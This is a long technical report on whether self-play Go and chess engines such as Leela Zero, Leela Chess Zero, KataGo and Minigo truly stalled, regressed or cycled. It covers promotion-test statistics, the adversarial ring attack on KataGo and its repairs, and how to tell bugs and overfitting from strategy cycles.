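Leela Zero's promotion test requires the same score as AlphaGo Zero's, 55% (a lead of 35 Elo points), but according to the project's FAQ, a sequential test can end the match early. In Vargo's thread, a user called nbc44 posted results from a Leela Zero match program. They fit a test that compares the possibility that the new network is only as strong as the old one with the possibility that it wins 55% of its games.

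evidence = wins × ln(0.55 / 0.50) + losses × ln(0.45 / 0.50)

Each win adds about 0.095 to the total, and each loss subtracts about 0.105. The match can stop when the total reaches +2.94 or −2.94, where the results are 19 times as likely under one possibility as under the other. A candidate that wins only a quarter of its games usually fails after about 50 games, which explains why many matches were so short.

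Successful candidates played longer matches. Vargo listed 11 promotions from 22 April to 14 May 2018, each after more than 400 games. Seven would not have reached +2.94. Another forum member, ez4u, said the rule in practice was a 55% win rate over 400 games, so the sequential test probably served mainly to drop hopeless candidates.

Under that rule, a slightly stronger network usually fails. A network that is 20 points stronger passes a 400-game match about one time in five, and one that is 35 points stronger passes about half the time. Until a candidate passes, the old network keeps producing games and the graph stays flat. When one does pass, the graph jumps by at least about 35 points.

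At the start of January 2018, a user complained in the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018) that the program had not improved since the new year. Four hours later, another member, Aram, reported a new network about 200 points stronger in self-play. Aram argued that AlphaGo Zero's training had similar pauses, but that they were hard to see on its published graph because DeepMind got through them so quickly.

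Leela Zero rejected most of the weaker networks it trained. A poster in Linscott's Leela Chess Zero thread thought it accepted every network, having misread the notice on its status page that "Not each trained network will be a strength improvement over the prior one." Rejected networks did not affect the rating curve, so a plateau could reflect slow progress, no progress or a series of candidates that were getting worse.

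Some plateaus had a more lasting cause, the small size of the network. In January 2018 it had only five blocks, and Aram expected it to reach its limit eventually. The developers planned to see how far a small network could go, fix the bugs, and then move to a larger one.

### A bug in the first 800,000 games

Aram, a user rather than a developer, also mentioned a bug that had made progress "extremely slow" over the first 800,000 games, but did not identify it. The release notes for version 0.6, which a user copied into the thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* in November 2017, list a fix for a fault that made the program play the endgame worse than intended. This could be the same bug, but the notes don't connect it with slow learning.

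At the 57,000 games a day reported with that release, the volunteers would have needed about two weeks to play 800,000 games. If Aram was right, the bug wasted much of that effort, but it only slowed improvement and did not cause a regression.

A few weeks after the complaint about the plateau, the project moved to a network with six blocks, each twice as wide as before. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, the user as0770 reported great improvements since a fix the day before. The larger network and the fix came within days of each other, so it is unclear from the report how much each contributed.

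### ELF as an outside opponent

In spring 2018, the Leela Zero project began testing its networks against a fixed opponent, a network released by the ELF team that could run in Leela Zero's own program. ELF won 93% of its games against network 132. Over the next three days, four promotions added 36, 36, 44 and 34 rating points, so network 136 was rated 150 points higher. Based on that gain, ELF should have won about 85% of its games against network 136, but it won 94%.

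Chance alone is a poor explanation for the missing improvement. Even in a match of only 100 games, an opponent with a true win rate of 85% would have less than a 1% chance of winning at least 94. The rise from 93% to 94%, however, is small enough to be luck. The result is therefore good evidence that Leela Zero had gained much less than 150 points against ELF, but not that it had become weaker.

A forum member called jokkebk offered three explanations in Vargo's thread:

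- The results were partly luck.
- The project had changed a setting called t to 1 when it introduced ELF, and the networks had quickly adapted to the new conditions. (The setting was probably the temperature, which controls how randomly the program chooses its moves in training games.)
- Leela Zero's style was becoming more like ELF's, and a weaker player with a similar style wins less often than one with a different style.

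Luck in the promotion matches, which tends to inflate self-play Elo, explains most of the gap. The forum member moha guessed that most networks promoted with a score of about 55% would really score around 52%. Vargo repeated network 144's promotion match with the same number of games, and its score dropped from 54.8% to 52.4%. If the true score in each of the four promotions was 52%, the total gain was about 56 Elo points, and ELF's win rate should have fallen only to about 91%.

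The explanation based on style fits the later results less well. Uberdude observed that Leela Zero's openings had become more like those of ELF's next version by the autumn, yet the networks had been winning more games against ELF, not fewer. Uberdude also collected the results of the test matches in 2018 in a thread that chut opened under the title *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*:

| Date | Leela Zero network | Self-play Elo | ELF's win rate |
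|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | 130–132 | 10,730 | 93% |
| Early May | 136 | 10,959 | 94% |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% |
| 29 July | 157 (15 blocks) | 11,806 | 72.5% |
| 30 July | 159 (20 blocks) | 11,844 | 79.5% |
| 16 August | 166 (20 blocks) | 12,065 | 74.0% |
| 25 August | 172 (20 blocks) | 12,236 | 69.7% |

(The table puts the first match slightly before network 132, so the first rise in self-play Elo is more than 150 points.)

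Leela Zero's deficit against ELF shrank from about 450 points in the first row to 145 in the last. This gain of roughly 300 points is only a fifth of the 1,506-point gain in self-play Elo, but it is far too large to be due to luck.

The table also contains a probable regression. Between networks 157 and 159, ELF's win rate rose by seven percentage points, so Leela Zero lost about 67 Elo points even though its self-play rating went up. The project had just moved from 15 blocks to 20, and the first 20-block network had entered the list with a slightly lower rating than its predecessor. Users in *Leela Zero progress thread* had expected the extra capacity to help later. The larger networks didn't catch up with the best 15-block one until about network 172.

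### What ELF's games changed

In May the project also began training its networks on ELF's self-play games, so Leela Zero was no longer a pure self-play system. ELF's games contained positions that Leela Zero's own play might never have produced, which could help with weaknesses that all Leela Zero versions shared.

The self-play rating turned sharply upward at about 10,800 points, and dfan confirmed in Vargo's thread that this was when the ELF games came in. The upturn is weak evidence that those games helped, because it includes the 150-point gain that made so little difference against ELF. The later gains were real, but the project ran no parallel training without ELF's games, so nobody knows how much those games contributed. Training on them may also have made Leela Zero better against ELF in particular, in which case the table would exaggerate its progress against other opponents.

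A contributor called bjiyxo trained a 40-block network on games from both programs. In August, the stronger second version of ELF scored only 58% against it. The project then also used this network's games to speed up the training of its 20-block series.

### The claim of no progress in four months

By November 2018 the official networks also had 40 blocks. On the 21st, hydrogenpi7 (2018) opened a thread titled *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo*. The user wrote that on average hardware and with equal thinking time, the 15-block network 157 from July still beat the latest 40-block network, but gave no match results.

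Vargo ran a ten-game match between network 157 and the newest network, 191, with 15 minutes per side, and 191 won 8–2. In the same thread, bernds had got a similar result but noticed that all the games were identical up to about move 40. Such a match might show only that network 157 misjudged one opening.

To get more varied games, bernds prepared 31 openings of eight moves each, mostly from even positions in professional games, and had each network play both colours. Network 191 now won by only 33–29. With 62 games, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the score is consistent with either a clear advantage for 191 or none. But it seemed to support the worrying explanation that the new networks had overfitted, learning the openings that occurred in their own games without getting better anywhere else.

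A report on Reddit made a stronger claim, that the 40-block networks were weaker than the 15-block one in games from preset openings. The discussion continued in issue 2044 on the project's GitHub page. According to a summary by the forum member sorin, the claim was wrong because the tester had used incorrect settings, which somehow affected games from preset openings but not ordinary games. Sorin didn't identify the settings in the summary or mention whether bernds had used them too. In any case, the match by bernds had not shown the new network to be weaker.

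The repeated openings may have had a technical cause. Leela Zero normally rotates or mirrors the board at random before evaluating a position, so its evaluations vary slightly. It also stores these evaluations to save time. A forum member called roy7 recalled that a common match tool did not restart the engine between games, so the stored evaluations stayed in memory and every new game began with the same ones.

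This could also explain a strange result Vargo had obtained in the spring. In nine matches of 403 to 10,000 games between networks 143 and 144, with one simulation per move, the win rate ranged from 35% to 66%. Win rates would almost never vary that much if the games were independent. If the engine was replaying a small number of games, the matches contained far less information than the same number of independent games would have.

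Vargo then played two more matches between networks 157 and 191 with equal thinking time. The first ended 5–5. In the second, each network had its own graphics card and could think during the opponent's turn, and 191 won 6–4. Including the earlier 8–2 result, 191 won 19 of the 30 games. If the networks were equally strong, it would win at least that many about one time in ten. Vargo later reported that the networks had improved even at about one second per move. hydrogenpi7 replied, "So basically I was wrong", and extended the supposed standstill to half a year.

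### Equal time and equal simulations

A 40-block network needs more calculation for each position than a 15-block one. On Vargo's two graphics cards, network 157 ran about 2,700 simulations per second and network 191 about 850, so with equal time the older network searched roughly three times as much.

In ELF OpenGo, each doubling of the simulations was worth about 200 Elo points. If the same held for Leela Zero, the speed of the smaller network, number 157, would be worth about 330 points. One of bjiyxo's 40-block networks had beaten network 157 by 337–63 in a match on the project's server, a lead of about 290 points. If that match gave both sides the same number of simulations, as promotion matches did, network 157 would be slightly stronger when both sides had equal time.

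nbc44 had measured the trade-off directly in September, with 3,200 simulations per move for the newer network and two to four times as many for network 157:

| Simulations for 157, relative to the newer network | Score of 157 against 176 | Score of 157 against 178 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 37% | – |
| 2.5 times | 51% | 39% |
| 3 times | 57% | 46% |
| 4 times | 59% | – |

Some of these matches had fewer than 70 games, so the exact percentages are unreliable. In a longer match with ten minutes per game, network 157 beat network 178 by 108–92, a margin that could also be due to chance.

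A match with equal simulations measures how much the network has learned, so it is the better test of whether training is making progress. A match with equal time measures how well the program plays on a particular graphics card, and the result can change with the card and the time limit. Uberdude, for example, wrote that the 40-block networks had long been stronger than network 157 at very short time limits, while 157 remained stronger at about 20 seconds per move on a mid-range card. Uberdude conceded that the complaint about equal time might have been justified a month earlier. Even then, the complaint would have been about the extra computing time a larger network needs, and would not have been evidence that training had stalled.

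### Whether any networks formed a cycle

A network can pass its promotion match and still lose to an older champion. Uberdude gave a hypothetical example in Vargo's thread in May 2018. Network A might beat B because B is bad at ladders, B might beat C because C is bad at capturing races, and C might beat A through better positional judgement. If the project promoted C, B, A and then a network that played like C, each new network would have beaten the one before it.

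Nobody in these discussions reported three actual networks that did this, and the matches between distant networks are evidence against it. The network at the end of Vargo's list of 11 promotions beat the one at the beginning 78–22. That is less than the 93% the individual matches predicted, but the newer network was clearly stronger. Vargo also tested every tenth network from 0 to 140 against network 70, in two matches of 100 games each. Network 0 lost every game, and network 140 won 99 in each match.

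These results make a long cycle very unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one among neighbouring networks. Network 70 is too weak to reveal a cycle among the later ones, since several networks that each beat it 99% of the time could still beat one another in a cycle. Its matches also used only 51 simulations per move.

Bill Spight proposed a stricter promotion test to detect lost skills. A candidate would have to beat older champions by larger margins, tested by giving those champions larger advantages, from a few points to two extra stones at the start. If an old champion did better than expected, it might have a skill that its successors had lost, and the candidate would train against it until the weakness was gone. However, users found that Leela Zero played poorly in games with extra stones, so an unexpected loss might only reflect that. Games without a handicap among all the recent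 champions would avoid this problem and would also show any cycle directly.

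## Repaired weaknesses that returned in KataGo

Matches between a program's own networks, like those Leela Zero's users played, can't reveal a weakness that all the networks share. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, had such a weakness for years. In 2022 outside researchers found it by training a second program to beat KataGo. Wu repaired the weakness, but the researchers retrained their program and it beat KataGo again. This has happened several times and looks like a strategy cycle, but it counts as one only if an early player in the sequence beats a late one.

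### The ring attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an exploiter, the type of agent that AlphaStar's league used to find weaknesses. The exploiter played against frozen KataGo networks, starting with early ones and moving on to stronger ones with more search, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

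The first exploiter got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained a second exploiter, which found a much more serious flaw.

As the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains, the exploiter builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the exploiter surrounds from outside and captures. A human player could easily save the ring by capturing the group inside it first. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The researchers' name for the attack, "cyclic", refers to the ring, not to a cycle of strategies.

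The exploiter had these results against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The same exploiter, without further training, also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

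The exploiter beats KataGo but is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a loop. The clustering procedure behind the spinning-top hypothesis would put them all in one cluster, although KataGo is far stronger than the others in ordinary play. But the loop does not show that KataGo's training cycled, because only one of the three players is a version of KataGo.

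### Repairs and retrained exploiters

Wu suspected that the network had learned a shortcut for counting a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. Each stone's position in the network would pass information to its neighbours, which works well for ordinary groups. In a ring, the information can travel full circle, so the network may count the same liberties again. In the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that such a shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and was over 70% confident that the network's design and a lack of examples were the main reasons for the flaw. Wu reported in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that in many positions, breaking the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded removed the misjudgement.

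In December 2022, the project began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023, KataGo without any search won 94% of 2,000 games against the original exploiter, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), and it won 47% of its games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 simulations per move.

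Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later networks:

| KataGo network | Win rate of the exploiter trained to beat it (4,096 simulations) | Win rate when KataGo searched more |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% | 72% (10 million) |
| May 2023 | 47% | 18% (100,000) |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536) |

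Some exploiters were better than others, so the rise since May 2023 does not show that KataGo became easier to beat. With 65,536 simulations, the December 2023 network lost 27% of its games to the exploiter trained against it but 35% to the one trained against its successor.

Between those two networks, Wu had added positions from the December exploiter's games to KataGo's training. That exploiter's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. The researchers needed only 293 more GPU-days of training to produce a new exploiter, which won by building larger, oblong rings.

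The researchers also found an attack that involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, and none of 200 after Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training data. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, Wu explained that the same shape is common in ordinary games, where the repetition rule rarely matters. The network's predictions for these positions did not change when Wu changed the rule.

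The gift exploiter won no games against the 2022 network, but this is not evidence that KataGo later regressed. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. The exploiter probably failed because it had learned to steer one particular network into those positions, and the 2022 network played differently.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

To test whether repeated repairs would remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and training an exploiter, starting with the June 2022 network and the original exploiter. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. The exploiter then trained against the improved defender. The defender's share of games against the exploiter was about 225 times the share of ring games in KataGo's first repair. Those earlier games had started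 from prepared positions and did not involve a real exploiter.

Over nine rounds, the exploiters needed 5,114 GPU-days of training, about 18 times the defenders' 282. The ninth exploiter still won 59% of its games against the ninth defender at 4,096 simulations and 42% at 65,536.

Later defenders still beat earlier exploiters as long as they could search at least 16 simulations per move, so they had not forgotten the old defences. However, their store of training games happened to be large enough to keep games from every earlier round, so their training continued to include the old attacks. The result might be different without them. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's list of specially trained networks, warns that one trained only on 9×9 boards "will have forgotten how to evaluate other sizes accurately". A stricter test would train the ninth defender for a long time without any ring positions and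 then play it against the original exploiter.

Later exploiters also generally beat earlier defenders, even though their smaller stores of games no longer included any from previous rounds. So between exploiters and defenders, early players did not end up beating later ones.

The results contain one loop that literally meets the definition of a strategy cycle. The original exploiter beats the original network, the ninth defender beats the original exploiter, and the original network beats the ninth defender. That last result comes from a regression in ordinary Go and has nothing to do with the ring weakness reopening. The extra training made the ninth defender about 107 Elo points weaker than the original network, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 simulations.

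Tseng and colleagues also trained two new exploiters against the ninth defender without using any of the earlier defenders. They won 81% and 91% of their games when the defender used 512 simulations, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096, so the nine rounds had given some protection. The exploiter that won 91% was trained starting from the original exploiter and formed similar rings, which is the closest the experiment came to an old strategy returning. But the ninth defender could still beat the original exploiter, so the two attacks must have differed in some way that affected the network's play.

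### A transformer with the same weakness

Convolutional networks may learn a faulty way to count liberties because they pass information only between neighbouring points. If so, a transformer might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer and trained the new network from scratch on its own self-play games. With 65,536 simulations per move, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

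The original exploiter, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 simulations. After further training, an exploiter won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations. In a constructed position on an 11×11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 2%, which was about right.

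The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design, though such a design may make it worse. A convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer. Ju and colleagues found that their network combining both designs reduced the attack's average success rate from 70% to 24%. A much deeper transformer might do better still, although the one in the experiment was already vulnerable on 13×13 boards, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

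Self-play is now a more likely cause, since all the programs known to have the weakness learned from games in which rings are rare. The transformer experiment does not prove this, because it did not include an equally strong program trained another way.

Both the transformer and the comparison network became more vulnerable to the original exploiter as they grew stronger. The exploiter had learned to beat strong networks, and a weaker one may not play the moves it relies on, so the increase may not be due to forgetting. To find out whether the early versions understood rings better, the researchers would have to test early and late versions on the same ring positions.

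### Cycle, narrow patch or fixed gap

There are three ways to interpret the return of the weakness, and they predict different results:

| Interpretation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy cycle | Old exploiters beat new networks again | Later defenders kept beating earlier exploiters |
| Patch too narrow | A somewhat different ring gets past the repair | Retrained exploiters won with different rings |
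| Fixed gap with many entrances | New exploiters also beat older networks | The ninth exploiter beat every defender, and the May 2024 exploiter beat older KataGo networks |

The results are evidence against a cycle, at least while the old positions stay in training. The success of new exploiters against older networks is especially informative, because the newest exploiter should have failed against networks from before the latest repair if each repair had fixed one weakness and created another. The other two interpretations are compatible, since one describes the repair and the other describes the weaknesses that remained.

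In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains why so many different attacks work. Rings differ in size, in whether they enclose a safe space of their own, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many liberties each group has. Ten such features with two possibilities each would make 1,024 kinds of ring fight. Self-play rarely produces any of them, so the network has many flaws. Once an exploiter finds one winning attack, its training does little to push it toward others, and Wu thinks it is largely arbitrary which one it finds.

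A similar repair had worked for the "flying dagger", a complicated opening sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Wu corrected the problem by adding positions from the sequence to the training games. The transformer trained without those positions. It lost one of its three games against professionals, and in that game it misplayed this opening. Prepared positions may have been enough to fix the flying dagger because a single opening sequence has far fewer variations than ring fights do.

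Tseng and colleagues note that a human player who knows how to stop one ring attack can almost certainly stop them all. KataGo had learned to stop particular kinds of ring attack without learning the general principle.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network seems to be the newest with available results against a retrained exploiter. KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their software would have needed extra work. Whether these networks can withstand a new exploiter is unknown.

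According to KataGo's list of extra networks, training to fix blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025, and a privately trained network released that April might lack some of the fixes. The list does not specify how many of these fixes concern rings. KataGo's 2025 notes on a very small network still describe large groups and capturing races as a weak point of neural networks in Go.

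By August 2026, KataGo had also released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It does not mention ring attacks, and the earlier experiment gives no reason to assume that a transformer alone would stop them.

In 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in a two-stone handicap series. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treats this as a first, though Pelrine had already beaten KataGo repeatedly with the ring attack. Shin apparently won without that attack, so the series is evidence about KataGo's strength in ordinary handicap games, but not about whether a new exploiter could still beat it.

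## Telling a strategy cycle from a bug, overfitting or a faulty test

When a newer checkpoint loses to an older one or its rating drops, a strategy cycle is only one possible cause. The network may have forgotten a skill or overfitted, training may have become unstable, the software may have a bug, or the test may be faulty. Researchers found evidence against a cycle in KataGo by playing old exploiters against new networks. Most projects have published much less evidence.

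The five causes can overlap. "Cycle" and "forgetting" describe what happened to a program's play, while overfitting and bugs are possible reasons for it, so a bug can also make a network forget. They still lead to different expectations:

| Cause | Payoff table | Outside opponents | Gap between training and test error | Effect of one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy cycle | Each version beats the one before, and an early one beats a late one | Better results against some styles, worse against others | No change | Adding old opponents breaks the loop |
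| Forgetting | Late versions do worse against versions that use the lost skill | Worse only against opponents who test the skill | No change, if the skill no longer comes up in training games | Bringing back the old positions restores the skill |
| Overfitting or unstable training | New versions lose to several recent ones, in a consistent order | Worse against nearly everyone | Overfitting widens it; instability can raise both errors | More new games or a different learning rate helps |
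| Software bug | Sudden drop when the faulty code first matters | Worse against everyone, if the bug affects play | Depends on the bug | Correcting the code helps, at once if only the playing program was wrong |
| Faulty measurement | The drop disappears in a repeat match | No drop in a sound test | No change | Correcting the test removes the drop |

Only the payoff table can establish a cycle, because a network that does worse against some outside opponents and not others could also have forgotten one skill.

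The gap between training error and test error is the best sign of overfitting, provided the test games are separate from the training games. In May 2018, the developers of Leela Chess Zero were discussing evidence that their two sets overlapped, which would have made the gap look too small. The gap also doesn't help detect forgetting. If the program stops playing an old attack, neither set of games contains it, and both errors can stay low while the program loses its defence against that attack.

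DeepMind limited overfitting by taking fewer positions from each game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a training run that used at most 30 positions per game on average, because successive positions are similar. This supports Dubslow's view that even one sample per position was a lot.

Thinking time can also help identify overfitting. A longer search depends more on the value output, so an overfitted value output should do most harm in slow games. In May 2018, after the repairs to Leela Chess Zero, Laskos found network 320 almost 200 Elo points stronger than network 237 when both played practically without search. With 15 minutes per game, the older network seemed stronger. The forum member jkiliani blamed the value output, which was still recovering from overfitting. However, there were only a few slow games, and a badly chosen search constant could have had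 a similar effect. Two days later, Laskos found the newest networks best at all time limits.

Running the same network in two separately written programs is a useful check for bugs. Leela Chess Zero had two such programs, and after one of the May repairs they gave nearly identical results. The developers concluded that there were probably no major bugs left, unless both programs had the same ones.

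### Sampling error and false promotions

Many apparent regressions are too small for the number of games behind them. In a match of n games without draws between nearly equal networks, the score has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so

standard error in Elo ≈ 347 / √n

Over 400 games between evenly matched players, the standard error of a measured Elo difference is about 17 points without draws, or about 12 if half the games are drawn. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 4,800 games without draws.

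A challenger only as strong as the current best player has about a 2% chance of passing AlphaGo Zero's promotion test by luck, or 2.5% if a score of exactly 55% is enough. If training has stalled and a project tests 100 candidates, two or three will probably pass. Each adds at least 35 Elo points to the graph, although the program has not improved.

Genuine improvements also look larger than they are. Suppose candidates differ in strength from the current network by random amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 Elo points. About 4% will pass the promotion match, and those that pass will lead by an average of 43 points in the match, but their true lead will average 11. The ten Leela Zero promotions that Vargo checked with a direct match were worth about 10 points each, though other assumptions could produce the same figure.

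A test from the middle of Leela Chess Zero's decline in May 2018 shows how misleading early results can be. In the forum thread *LCZero progress* (2018), a member called majortom played three networks against one another to look for a regression, with 714 simulations per move, and posted the ratings as the games came in:

| Games per network | Network 239 | Network 253 | Network 262 |
|---|---|---|---|
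| 56 | −37 | +37 | 0 |
| About 163 | +6 | +11 | −17 |
| 212 | +18 | +16 | 0 |
| About 280 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| 308 | 0 | +3 | +4 |

The measured gap between the networks was 74 points after 56 games but only 4 after 308. Someone who stopped at about 163 games would have reported that network 262 had regressed. The final margin of error was about 32 points, so the test rules out a collapse in strength at this search depth, but not a moderate loss.

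Chance can also produce apparent cycles. To count cycles, Sanjaya and colleagues write a 1 wherever one player beats another and a 0 elsewhere, then multiply the matrix by itself twice. The numbers on the diagonal give the cycles of three that pass through each player. But three equal players have a one-in-four chance of appearing to form a cycle. According to the formula in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015), 30 players form 4,060 groups of three. If all 30 were equally strong, about 1,015 of these groups would look like cycles. (The paper gives 4,060 as the maximum number of cycles, but a tournament of 30 without draws can contain at most 1,120.) A count of cycles therefore means little without a comparison to the number that chance would produce.

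*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) tested a measure of cyclic play on simulated games where the measure's true value was known. The estimates approached the true value more slowly in rock-paper-scissors than in a version with only rock and scissors, which has no cycle. Developers who suspect a cycle may therefore need more games than those who only want to rank their networks.

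Playing more games reduces the uncertainty about one checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether another training run would have gone the same way. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), a study of a Chinese card game, separates these two kinds of uncertainty by comparing matched training runs. Few of the large projects could afford to repeat a run, and the small studies that can don't always use the repeats to look for cycles. *ShuttleArena* (2026), on simulated badminton, compares ways of choosing past opponents across five independent runs, but its detailed table of matchups covers only one of them.

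### Van den Bergh's objections and other measurement faults

In April 2018, Michel Van den Bergh raised two objections to Leela Chess Zero's progress graph in the forum thread that Linscott had opened. First, the project used the same matches to select networks and to measure their progress. Networks that got lucky in their match were more likely to pass, and their inflated scores then went onto the graph. Measuring progress with a second match, played after the decision, would avoid this bias. The problem was probably worse for Leela Zero than for Leela Chess Zero, which by then accepted nearly every network.

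Van den Bergh considered the second objection more serious. Each match used only a few openings, and the networks' favourite openings changed over time. If B leads A by 30 points in one opening and C leads B by 30 points in another, those results don't show how C would do against A. But the graph was made by adding such results together as if they measured the same thing. Van den Bergh thought it was right to let the networks choose their own openings in matches for selecting networks, but not in matches for measuring progress.

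Go programs have the same problem. In *CGOS source on github*, a discussion started by Yamashita (2021), Wu described pairs of programs that enter the flying dagger opening in perhaps 30% of their games. One side may then fall into the same trap nearly every time. Some randomness in move choice doesn't prevent this, because the programs favour certain moves so strongly. Wu suggested starting games from many positions in human professional games, at about move 20, and playing each position twice with the colours reversed. If a cycle disappears under these conditions, it depended on a few openings. Wu added that varied starting positions would not remove the effect of ladders, which can come up from any opening.

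The same discussion includes a program that lost about 450 rating points without getting weaker. Rémi Coulom reconnected his Go program Crazy Stone to the CGOS server after about three years, with the same network and hardware, and its rating fell from 4,065 to 3,618. Coulom suspected that the rating scale had drifted because older programs had left the server. Those programs had linked the ratings of the weakest and strongest programs, since they easily beat the weakest and lost just as clearly to the strongest. A developer who compared a new network's rating with an old one from the same server could have mistaken this drift for a large regression.

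A simple setup error can change a match result slightly or reverse it. Facebook (2018) first reported that ELF OpenGo had beaten Leela Zero 200–0, then discovered that Leela Zero had been playing with too little time. With 50 seconds per move for both sides, the score was 198–2. But when someone converted ELF's network to Leela Zero's format, the converted network lost so badly that the Leela Zero project cancelled the match, according to Uberdude in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. The conversion was faulty, and a working version later beat Leela Zero easily.

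Even a statistically convincing result may not show that a program has regressed. In August 2018, Vargo played Leela Zero's network 157 against the higher-rated network 161 with equal time, and 157 won 39 of 50 games. Luck is very unlikely to explain that score, but 161 was a larger, slower network, so the match did not show that training had made the program worse.

### Coincidences and simultaneous changes

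Leela Chess Zero's decline of May 2018 began on the day the project released version 0.8. In Flesher's thread, the forum member syzygy inferred that one of the roughly 100 changes since version 0.7 had probably introduced a severe bug. Soon afterwards, syzygy found that the proposed fix corrected a fault from 8 April, before version 0.7 came out, so that fault could not by itself explain why the decline started in May.

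A decline that starts soon after a release is weak evidence that the release caused it, because releases are so frequent. If a project publishes a new version every week, a decline with some other cause has a three-in-seven chance of starting within three days of the latest release. Even if a bad release always caused a decline within three days, the timing would multiply the odds that the release was responsible by only about 2.3, raising a 50% chance to 70%. Leela Chess Zero reached version 0.10 less than two weeks after version 0.8, so the timing was even weaker evidence there. The release also contained about 100 changes, so tracing the decline to it would still not have shown which change was responsible.

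Lyudmil Antonov, a statistician, made a similar argument about the rule that accepted networks up to 50 Elo points weaker. Three long dips in the rating had followed its introduction. But Antonov acknowledged that progress had slowed some time before the rule, and Van den Bergh replied that the graph was too flawed to settle the question. Timing was also misleading in test40. The trouble began with a cut in the learning rate, but the cut had only exposed an older fault in the playing program.

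A fix that seems to work is better evidence, unless the developers make several changes at once. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, and comparing the old system with the new one tests only two of them. For example, KataGo's second large run overtook the first in just over three days instead of a week. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* attributes this to major bug fixes and minor optimisations together, so the result doesn't show how much of the speedup came from fixing the bugs.

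Making changes one after another helps only if each has enough time to take effect. After a fault in the training data is fixed, the stored games still include faulty ones, and the network may need many training steps to unlearn what it learned from them. Leela Chess Zero's repairs in May came within days of each other. Dubslow proposed a freeze on new features, and everyone seemed to agree. The most convincing test would be to apply a fix, remove it and apply it again, or to train two copies of the same checkpoint, identical except that only one has the fix.

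### Minigo's record of bugs

Minigo was an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero for Go. *Minigo* (2019) reports that after ten days of training on 800 of Google's specialised processors, the program could play evenly with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The developers also published their notes on each run as *Results*, which describes many bugs and several explanations that they later revised.

The first run, on a 9×9 board, improved rapidly even though its batch normalisation was completely wrong. The developers thought this error had probably slowed learning about tenfold. A rising rating therefore does not prove that the software works. Success on the small board was also not a reliable guide to the full-size board, where the second run had further normalisation faults and mistimed its learning-rate cuts by a factor of ten.

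In the third run, the value error on the training games fell much lower than the developers expected. They suspected overfitting caused by poorly mixed games, and the network's very different evaluations of rotated copies of the same position supported that suspicion. They then found a major bug in the code that prepared the training data. The network had effectively been learning from noise, and the remedy was to repair the code.

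The fifth version improved dramatically after a learning-rate cut, then lost nearly all the gain. Its value output eventually did worse than chance on games kept out of training, which is strong evidence of overfitting but doesn't show the cause. The developers considered poor mixing, the learning rate and a shortage of new games as possible causes, then used the rest of the run to experiment freely with settings.

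When a later run stalled in a similar way, the developers found an engine bug that looked serious but affected fewer than 0.01% of games. They then returned to an earlier checkpoint and tested whether too few games were being played to the end without resignation. The program learns the endgame from such games, which also show whether it resigns too early. The developers raised the share of these games from 5% to 20%. After a plateau in the ninth version, they suspected that 20% was too high and reduced it to 10%.

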